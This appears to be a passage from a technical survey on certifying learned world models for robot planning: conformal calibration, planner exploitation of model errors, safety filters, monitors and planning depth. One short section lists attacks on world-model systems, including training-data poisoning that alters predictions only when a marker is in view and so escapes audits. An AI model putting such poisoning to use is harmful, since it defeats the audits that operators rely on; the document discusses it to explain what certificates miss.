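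In *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the plan the model ranked best failed on 68 of 112 short manipulation tasks from the Metaworld benchmark. In all 68, the result was farther from the goal than predicted, typically 2.3 times as far. A search four times as large lowered the predicted distance on 108 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, most failures instead occurred because the planner never tried a working plan that the model would have preferred. There the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how large the prediction errors were relative to the real differences between plans.

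Held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model performs on a planner's proposals. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies scorers that learn a reward from human preferences, which a planner can exploit just as it can exploit a transition model. One scorer had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true return. Another had a correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

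Not every study finds that harder optimization exploits the model more. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2, and combining a gradient-based planner with sampling did not increase the overestimate compared with sampling alone. The paper attributes the overestimate to how the value function was trained. However, it compares the planners with one another, not with recorded behaviour, so they could all be exploiting the model to a similar degree.

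Training a policy inside a model involves a much longer search, which can take the policy much farther from the data. Singh trained policies in three rebuilt ANYmal D simulators. Their predicted returns were 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the published simulator, but in a separate physics simulator the new policies fell in every episode. The learned simulators had predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes. The states and commands in the new policies' rollouts were about seven times as far from the training data as those of the published walking policy. The recordings contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from.

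### What the replies guarantee

A tube with a correct error set needs no adjustment for selection, because it covers every plan that stays in its region. For statistical certificates, researchers have proposed several remedies:

| Reply | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on closed-loop episodes | Coverage for the plans the planner really executes | The planner, its margin and its tasks stay the same |
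| Cover all candidates jointly | Coverage for whichever candidate the planner picks | The candidates do not depend on the calibration errors |
| Stay near the data | The failure rate rises by at most a known factor | A limit on how much more often the planner picks any plan |
| Penalize uncertainty | None by itself | |
| Adapt the margin during use | A long-run average failure rate | Limited errors, measured after every step |

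#### Calibrating on closed-loop episodes

The most direct remedy is to let the planner control the robot, record the model's errors on the plans it executes, and calibrate on those. But the new margin changes which plans the planner picks, and so changes the errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circular dependence for robots that share a space with people or vehicles, whose behavior also changes in response to the robot.

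Suppose the cart needs a margin of 4 centimetres when its planner uses none, and each centimetre the planner uses raises the required margin by half a centimetre, because wider detours lead through less familiar places. Repeated calibration then gives margins of 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 centimetres, approaching 8. Until the margins converge, each is too small for the planner that uses it. For example, a planner with a 7-centimetre margin needs 7.5. If each centimetre of margin raised the requirement by more than a centimetre, the margins would keep growing. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, derives conditions under which such a process converges.

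*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a limit on how strongly the errors respond to a change in the planner. If the engineer knows that the errors grow by at most half a centimetre per centimetre of margin, the first calibration is enough, because the margin $m$ must satisfy $m \ge 4 + m/2$, which gives a minimum of 8 centimetres. That limit is another premise that someone has to justify. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the existing calibration data to allow for the new policy. This reduces the need for new recordings, but reweighting cannot add situations that are missing from the existing ones.

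An engineer can also avoid this circularity by choosing the planner and its margin first, then running new episodes and counting the failures, without adjusting anything afterwards. The result applies to that planner with that margin.

#### Covering every candidate

If each of $m$ candidate plans has a bound that fails with probability at most $\alpha/m$, the probability that any of them fails is at most $\alpha$. Zhu and colleagues point out that the guarantee then holds however the planner chooses among the plans. For 90% coverage across 100 plans, each bound needs 99.9% coverage. In the example with normal errors, this widens the bound only from 1.28 to 3.09 standard deviations. The data requirement is harder to meet, because 99.9% coverage takes at least 999 calibration cases instead of nine.

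The planner that Jia and colleagues tested on PushT evaluates 9,000 candidates per plan, so it would need about 90,000 cases. It also builds later candidates by varying the best-scoring earlier ones, so the calibration plans would have to come from the same kind of search. A less demanding option in a simulator is to execute all 100 candidates from each calibration start and record only the largest error. Nine starts are then enough for 90% coverage, but a physical robot can rarely return to the same state 100 times.

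*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) aims for coverage within each group of cases that lead to the same action. If a car can brake, swerve or continue, a 90% bound would have to hold in 90% of the cases where it brakes, and likewise for swerving and continuing. This is harder than calibrating for fixed groups because the bounds help determine which action the car takes, and so which group each case falls into.

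#### Staying near the data

If the planner picks no plan more than $C$ times as often as it occurs in the audit data, a failure rate of $\alpha$ in the audit becomes at most $C\alpha$ in use. With a 1% failure rate and $C = 5$, the limit is 5%. When the planner chooses among $N$ plans drawn from the audited distribution, $C$ is at most $N$, so the limit is $N\alpha$, the same as the joint bound for all candidates.

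*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) builds a certificate from similar quantities. It compares the planner with each fixed action, using the predicted gain, the model's error on the training distribution and the planner's distance from recorded behaviour. The model passes if no fixed action is estimated to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance. If it fails, the terms show whether the error is too large, the planner strays too far or the gain is too small. The certificate depends on the accuracy of these estimates.

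Other methods keep plans close to the data but provide no certificate. Liu and colleagues generate plans with a network trained on recordings and use the dynamics model to choose among them. With 100 plans, the real distance to the subgoal was 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested. A second version improves the plans with a few search steps and penalizes moving far from the original proposal.

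On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most relevant recorded action sequences and executed the result without using the model. This solved 127 tasks, while letting the model pick one of the same 30 sequences solved at most 87. Averaging also beat a search that started from recorded sequences, mostly by placing the robot's hand correctly. It did badly where the path had to be precise. Averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks in which an agent had to pass through a door, because the recorded agents had gone through at different times.

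#### Penalizing uncertainty

Another common approach subtracts the disagreement among an ensemble of models from a plan's score. This can steer a planner away from unfamiliar states, but it does not guarantee coverage unless someone calibrates the disagreement on the plans the planner picks. The penalty also misses mistakes that all the models share, as on the slippery patch described earlier.

The penalty's weight is also hard to set. For ANYmal D, the disagreement is too small by a factor that grows with the horizon, so no single weight is right for the whole rollout. In one simulator that Singh trained on six million steps, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end its simulated episodes after a single step.

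#### Adapting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal methods update the margin as errors come in. In a simple version, the margin $r_t$ changes after each step by

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$ centimetre, a miss widens the margin by 0.9 centimetres and a success narrows it by 0.1. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

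$$\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T} = \alpha + \frac{r_{T+1} - r_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the errors are bounded, the margin is too, so the last term shrinks towards zero and the miss rate approaches 10%. The argument doesn't assume exchangeability, so it holds even if the planner exploits the model or the road turns icy.

However, the result is only a long-run average. If errors never exceed 20 centimetres and the margin starts at zero, up to 30 of the first 100 steps can be misses. Misses can also cluster at dangerous moments. Suppose the margin has shrunk to 5 centimetres during easy driving and the errors jump to 15 centimetres near a wall. The method then misses 12 times in a row before the margin is wide enough, and any one of those misses may be a collision. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* calls time-averaged guarantees undesirable for this kind of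 planning.

### Filters that avoid unfamiliar predictions

The latent safety filters described earlier can overestimate safety in situations that the training data do not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat unreliable predictions as a further kind of failure. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and compute a disagreement $u$ that leaves out the noise each member expects. The safety margin becomes

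$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the original margin, $\epsilon$ a threshold and $\kappa$ a scaling factor. The margin is negative if the model predicts a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The filter then solves the usual reachability problem with this margin, so it can intervene before the robot reaches a state from which every action has an uncertain outcome.

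Split conformal prediction sets the threshold using held-out trajectories. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, so on most new trajectories like the training data, only a small fraction of steps exceed the threshold. It does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation, because the calibration data contains no examples of those. Misses still depend heavily on the threshold. For a simulated car with a known safe set, raising it 0.3 above the calibrated value reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognized from 95% to 43%.

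In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. The earlier latent filter reduced this to 30%, and the new one to 20%. The new filter also overrode more actions than the earlier one (38% versus 7%), and more of its runs timed out (8% versus 1%). Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system. They assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state, and note that a model can be wrong in familiar states too.

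### When the hazard ignores the robot

In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda avoid the circular dependence for one source of error, the forecast of a moving hazard. Their controller draws several blocks of actions from a trained policy and discards those that fail a safety check. A learned critic then chooses among the rest.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the hazard, the sensors tracking it and the forecaster do not depend on the robot. A pedestrian, for example, is assumed to walk the same path whatever the robot does. The forecast errors then have the same distribution under every controller, so one calibration is valid for all of them. The calibrated margin covers the largest forecast error of the whole episode, so whatever the critic chooses, forecast errors cannot make the plan look better than it is by more than that margin. If the pedestrian steps aside for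 the robot or hurries to pass in front of it, the guarantee no longer follows.

The calibration leaves out the error in predicting the robot's own motion, which depends on the chosen actions. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, the margin for this error was 3 centimetres, the 95th percentile of the predictor's errors. Some errors exceed that margin, so selection could favour blocks whose clearance the predictor overstates. The tests showed no sign of this. Violations occurred only in episodes that included a fallback block that had failed the check, and there were none in the 554 episodes in which the robot executed only certified blocks.

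The critic was much easier to exploit. In the blocked-route test described earlier, the share of runs that completed the task without a violation fell from 81% with 8 candidates per decision to 37% with 256 and 14% with 1,024. The safety guarantee does not depend on the critic, but as the number of candidates grew, the critic's errors increasingly determined which certified block the robot executed.

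### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Coverage measures how often a certificate holds on randomly drawn inputs, so it does not describe how often the certificate holds when an attacker chooses them. If a certificate fails for one input in a thousand, an attacker who can find such inputs and present them to the system can make it fail every time. Increasing the coverage to 99.99% makes these inputs rarer, but the certificate still fails on those that remain.

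The survey by Wang and colleagues divides a system built around a world model into six stages and lists published attacks on each. The attacks target training data and observations, the model's internal state, its predictions, the planner, the actions, and the feedback used for updates. Tampering with training data is particularly hard for an audit to detect. If it changes the model's predictions only when a certain marker is in view, the model's errors on held-out recordings without the marker will look normal.

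Worst-case certificates are better suited to attacks that stay within their assumptions. A tube that allows for a position error of 2 centimetres remains valid if an attacker shifts the sensor reading, provided the total error is at most 2 centimetres. It gives no guarantee if the attacker shifts the reading by a metre or disables the brakes.

### Changes to an audited model

An audit also stops applying when the model changes, and checking only short forecasts can miss the damage. Developers often compress models so they can run on a robot's computer. Singh pruned rebuilt ANYmal D models by setting the smallest 30% of their weights to zero, then measured how much of their advantage over a forecast of no change remained. The pruned models kept 90% of it one step ahead and 39% at two seconds, but at 7.4 seconds they were worse than the forecast of no change. A short period of further training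 restored the lost accuracy.

Results for one model may not carry over to another. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did little harm to the rebuilt models, which kept 97% of their advantage at two seconds. The same rounding tripled the published model's error at that horizon, from 0.40 to 1.21, which is worse than the 0.80 error from forecasting no change. Jia and colleagues saw a similar difference on PushT when both models' predictors were rounded to 4 bits. They tested a planner that started from recorded actions, and its successes out of 96 fell from 86 to 6 with one model, but only from 85 to 67 with the other.

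Even an update that reduces prediction error can make a model worse for its purpose. Singh fine-tuned copies of the published model on data from the physics simulator used for testing. All 18 tested copies predicted more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, but for 13 of them, most of the policies trained inside the copy failed to walk.

For an open-loop certificate, a new audit may need no new recordings, because the engineer can run the changed model on the same held-out data and recompute the scores. A closed-loop calibration has to be repeated on the robot or in a simulator, because a changed model leads the planner to different plans. In both cases, the engineer should not use the calibration data to choose between versions of the model. If the engineer picks the best of 20 compressed copies on that data, its score will be partly due to luck and will usually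 overstate how accurate the copy is.

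## What certified horizons have changed in practice

Experiments so far have found some benefit from using certified horizons for decisions that depend only on whether a forecast is still accurate, such as when to take the next sensor reading. They have found no clear benefit for decisions that depend on whether the robot completes its task, such as how far ahead to plan.

### Deciding when to observe

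Suppose a system forecasts from its last observation and can afford only a few new ones. In *Certified World Models*, Wang derives what a wrong growth estimate costs it. Let $H$ be the number of steps for which a forecast stays within the tolerance and $L$ the length of the episode. If the estimate overstates the growth rate $c$ times, the horizon comes out as $H/c$ and the system observes $c$ times too often. To last the whole episode it then needs

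$$B = c\,\frac{L-H}{H}$$

observations after the first.

With a perfect transition model and a starting error of 1 millimetre, the cart's horizon is 25 steps, so it needs 39 further position readings in an episode of 1,000 steps. If the estimated growth rate is twice the true one, the cart needs 78. With that estimate, a cart limited to 39 readings would use them up before the halfway point, and its forecasts would be outside the tolerance for the last 49% of the episode. If the estimate is instead 24% too low, the cart takes a reading every 33 steps, and its forecasts are outside the tolerance for the last 8 steps before each reading, however many readings it is allowed.

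Wang tested this on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system. The convolutional network made all the forecasts, and only the growth estimate that set the observation schedule varied. One estimate came from the same network and the other from the dense network, which overstated the growth rate by a factor of 2.9 to 5.2. Both schedules had the same limited number of observations. Over 20 training seeds, the median share of steps outside the tolerance was 10% with the accurate estimate and 63% with the inflated one, and the accurate estimate did better in every seed. The schedule based on the inflated estimate needed a median of 3.0 times as many observations to do as well, close to the 3.5 that the formula predicts for the median inflation.

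Data from real rollouts can correct a bad estimate. When Wang reset the inflated horizon to the one measured on real rollouts, the median gap between the two schedules over ten seeds shrank from 52 percentage points to 6. The accurate estimate therefore removes the need to collect those rollouts, which matters only if they are hard to collect. A scheduler that used no growth estimate and adjusted its interval based on observed errors also found a good schedule, but it needed about three times as many observations.

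The comparison leaves out a simple alternative, which is to space the observations evenly when the episode length and the number of observations are known. In Wang's own model of error growth, even spacing does exactly as well as a perfect growth estimate. With 39 readings over 1,000 steps, that means one reading every 25 steps. A certificate is more useful for deciding how many observations to make, or when the episode length is unknown.

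Singh found that a fixed restart schedule is hard to beat on ANYmal D too. One version of the simulator restarted from the true state whenever its predicted joint angles and speeds became inconsistent. Its error over 368 steps was 10% higher than with the same number of restarts at regular intervals. Triggers based on ensemble disagreement also did worse than the fixed schedule.

Tests on a second system, a ring of 24 coupled pendulums, also suggest that the result depends on the accuracy of the growth estimate. The dense network overstated the growth rate in only some training runs. The accurate estimate had a clear advantage in 17 of the 20 runs where the dense network's rate was at least 1.5 times too high, and in none of the other 10. But when Wang divided a fixed number of observations among several Lorenz-96 systems in proportion to their estimated growth rates, the accurate estimates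 did not help. The network underestimated growth in the least chaotic systems, which then received too few observations.

### Monitoring a running robot

Wang also used some of the TD-MPC2 models from the earlier audit as monitors. A monitor reads an expensive sensor every few steps and forecasts the latent state in between. At each reading, it raises an alarm if the forecast's relative error exceeds 0.2, then restarts the forecast from the measured state. The robot's policy always acts on true observations, so the monitor cannot affect it.

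The table compares how long forecasts lasted in the audit and in the monitors. Each number is the measured horizon divided by the certified one.

| Task | In the audit | In the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, three models | 0.43, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.67 |
| Spinning an object with a finger, one model | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Walker, three models | 0.94, 0.95, 1.02 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

For the cheetah, the monitors' forecasts expired about when the audit had predicted. The audit based that prediction on errors measured in the simulator. The growth formula alone would have given a horizon about twice as long for two of the three models. Wang set the interval between sensor readings to a third of the certified horizon or two steps, whichever was longer, and this left enough margin. When a simulated fault froze the motors, the monitors detected it every time, with a median delay of no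 more than one reading interval.

The walker's forecasts expired much sooner than predicted. Wang attributes this to episodes in which the policy lets the walker fall over, because the model's predictions fail almost immediately once it is on the ground. The audit figures may also have been too favourable. Ratios from other episodes went as low as 0.16, so 0.37 to 0.63 is within the range already seen. The monitors still detected at least 90% of the motor faults.

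The audit had abstained on some of the models with the most and least useful monitors. On two other finger-spinning models, errors stayed so small that with a reading every 24 steps, the forecast was outside the tolerance only 4.0% and 5.6% of the time. On LeWorldModel, it was outside half the time even with a reading every second step. The difference between these cases was visible in the measured errors but not in the growth rate.

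### Choosing how far to plan

Wang directly tested whether a certified horizon is a good planning depth by training a model on the Acrobot task, in which an arm must be swung upright, and running a sampling planner at several depths. The certified horizon was 82 steps, at the tolerance where certified and measured horizons agreed best. The planner scored best at a depth of 41 steps, averaging −264 compared with −282 at 82. Under the benchmark's usual scoring, which deducts a point for every step until the arm is upright, this means the arm got there 18 steps sooner on average. At depths of 164 steps or more, the planner never got the arm upright.

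A second model had a certified horizon of 156 steps and did best at a depth of 78. Wang concludes that the certified horizon is about twice the best depth. But the only reported depths are half, one and two times the certified horizon, so the best depth could be some way from half.

The certificate gave a planning depth that worked without any tuning, which is useful if tuning takes a lot of time or compute. It is less clear that planning has to fail beyond that depth. A planner that looks 164 steps ahead has to choose 164 actions, and the search may fail for that reason alone. Running the same planner with the true dynamics as its model would show how much of the failure comes from prediction error.

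In a controlled version of Lorenz-96, limiting the planner to the certified horizon made no difference, because that horizon was hundreds of steps long and the planner worked best when planning only a few steps ahead.

The study of conformal trust horizons tested whether the certified horizon predicts the best planning depth on PickCube, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a cube. With the first model Wang trained, planning 3 or 4 steps ahead brought the arm closer to the goal and planning 8 steps ahead took it away. The model's error passed the tolerance at about the depth where planning stopped helping. This pattern did not hold across ten models. Three failed at every depth, and the best depths for the others were spread over 2, 3, 4 and 8 steps. The rank correlation between the certified horizon and the best depth was −0.15 ($p = 0.60$). The test was too weak to rule out a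 link, since ten models give less than a 40% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6.

The PickCube models had a more basic problem in that they barely used the action. Replacing the real action with zero left their one-step error unchanged. Wang suspects that the latent state describes positions but not velocities. A planner cannot use such a model to compare actions at any planning depth. A horizon certificate would not reveal this problem, because a model can stay within the tolerance while ignoring the small effect of each action.

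Evidence on safety is also missing. In *Certified World Models*, Wang tested whether taking a new observation before the forecast expired would keep a system out of an unsafe region. The system entered the region equally often at every observation interval, because the planner was too weak to control it even with fresh observations.

### The task's own tolerance

Wang explains the difference between observing and planning with a tolerance that belongs to the task. Suppose performance suffers only when the prediction error exceeds some level $\theta$, while the certificate uses a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. If errors grow at a constant rate $\lambda$, the two horizons differ by

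$$H(\varepsilon) - H(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\theta}.$$

For the cart, a tolerance of 10 centimetres gives a horizon of 25 steps. If the cart has to line up with a charging plug to within 2 centimetres, the useful horizon is 16 steps. A cart that takes a reading every 25 steps would be too inaccurate for 9 of them, although it never violates its certificate. On an open track where 50 centimetres is good enough, the useful horizon is 34 steps, so the same cart would take about 36% more readings than necessary.

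The 2-centimetre tolerance depends on the plug, so it can't be derived from an analysis of how the cart's errors grow. When the decision is whether a forecast is still within $\varepsilon$, the task's tolerance and the certificate's are the same by definition, and only the certificate's accuracy matters. The tolerance for avoiding a wall is nearly as easy to find, because a map shows the clearance. For swinging up an arm or walking, someone has to find the tolerance by running the task.

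Wang indirectly measured how much model error the task tolerates by having a TD-MPC2 agent replan less often and follow the model's predictions in between. The certified horizon was about 6 steps, but the return already fell when the agent replanned every second step. The measured error also passes 0.05 at that point, so Wang puts the task's tolerance at 0.05 instead of the certificate's 0.2.

Wang suggests that issuing the certificate at the task's tolerance would close the gap. This follows from the equation above but not from the audit formula, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a longer horizon. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.05 in that formula lengthens the horizon from about 6 steps to between 10 and 12, but the task needs only 1 or 2. A certificate for this agent would have to start from the model's actual error.

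### Training policies inside a model

Singh tested the assumption behind certified horizons, that a model with better predictions is more useful, but did not use the horizons to train policies for ANYmal D.

All 18 fine-tuned copies of the published simulator mentioned earlier predicted better than the original at one and eight steps, but 13 failed as training environments for policies. Singh trained two or three policies in each copy, on 100-step rollouts, and scored their walking in the physics simulator. A policy scores near 1 if it follows its speed commands without falling, and 0.07 if it stands still. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15. The two policies trained in the published simulator scored 0.61 and 0.57.

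| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed | Average walking scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

A test covering only the first eight steps would have ranked every copy above the original. The three copies with the lowest error over those steps all failed.

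Errors over longer rollouts were a better warning, since only 2 of the 18 copies beat the original at 100 steps. But the 100-step error did not reliably rank the simulators by how well their policies performed (the rank correlation was +0.16, with an interval from −0.34 to +0.65). Singh also trained a simulator from scratch on six million steps of physics data. It predicted better than the original at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the published walking policy, which never fell inside the original, fell in 39% of the episodes the new simulator predicted.

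Running a trusted policy inside the simulator was the most informative check. Two measurements from this test, how well the policy followed its commands and how much the ensemble disagreed, ranked the original and the 18 copies with correlations of about 0.8. But all 19 simulators come from the same model, so the test may mostly measure how far fine-tuning has moved each copy from the original. The test also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator will not have.

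Singh does not know why better predictions led to worse policies. The reward penalty for ensemble disagreement may be the cause. Disagreement rose in every copy except those fine-tuned for 5 steps on walking data, and the larger penalty would make walking harder to learn. Another possibility is that Singh measured the errors along recorded commands, while a policy in training tries many others. In either case, lowering the tolerance on recorded data would not solve the problem, because the errors that matter occur outside that data.

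### Rollouts that adapt their length

A developer can also adjust rollout length to the model's current uncertainty without certifying anything. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz did this in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), while training an ANYmal D model on about six million simulated steps. Each training rollout ends when the average disagreement among five output heads reaches a threshold, but never before 4 steps or after 32. The threshold is the typical disagreement between predictions two steps ahead, measured at the end of a short warm-up period. As the model improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts get longer.

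The table gives prediction errors in standard deviations, and the number of rollout steps each method needed to match the accuracy of training with 32-step rollouts.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

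The adaptive method needed 72% fewer rollout steps than training with 32-step rollouts. Most of that saving comes from using shorter rollouts, not from adapting their length, since a fixed length of 8 steps saved 66%. The adaptive method's clearer advantage is its lower error over 160 steps.

Zymla and colleagues then recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and trained a new model with the same schedule, ignoring the new model's uncertainty. It was just as accurate. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, and the uncertainty estimate served to find a good schedule without tuning. Zymla and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic with no coverage guarantee, and suggest that a conformal quantile from held-out rollouts could provide one.

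The better long-range accuracy did not lead to better policies here either. Zymla and colleagues trained policies in an adaptive model and in a fixed-length one and found no clear difference between the two sets of policies.
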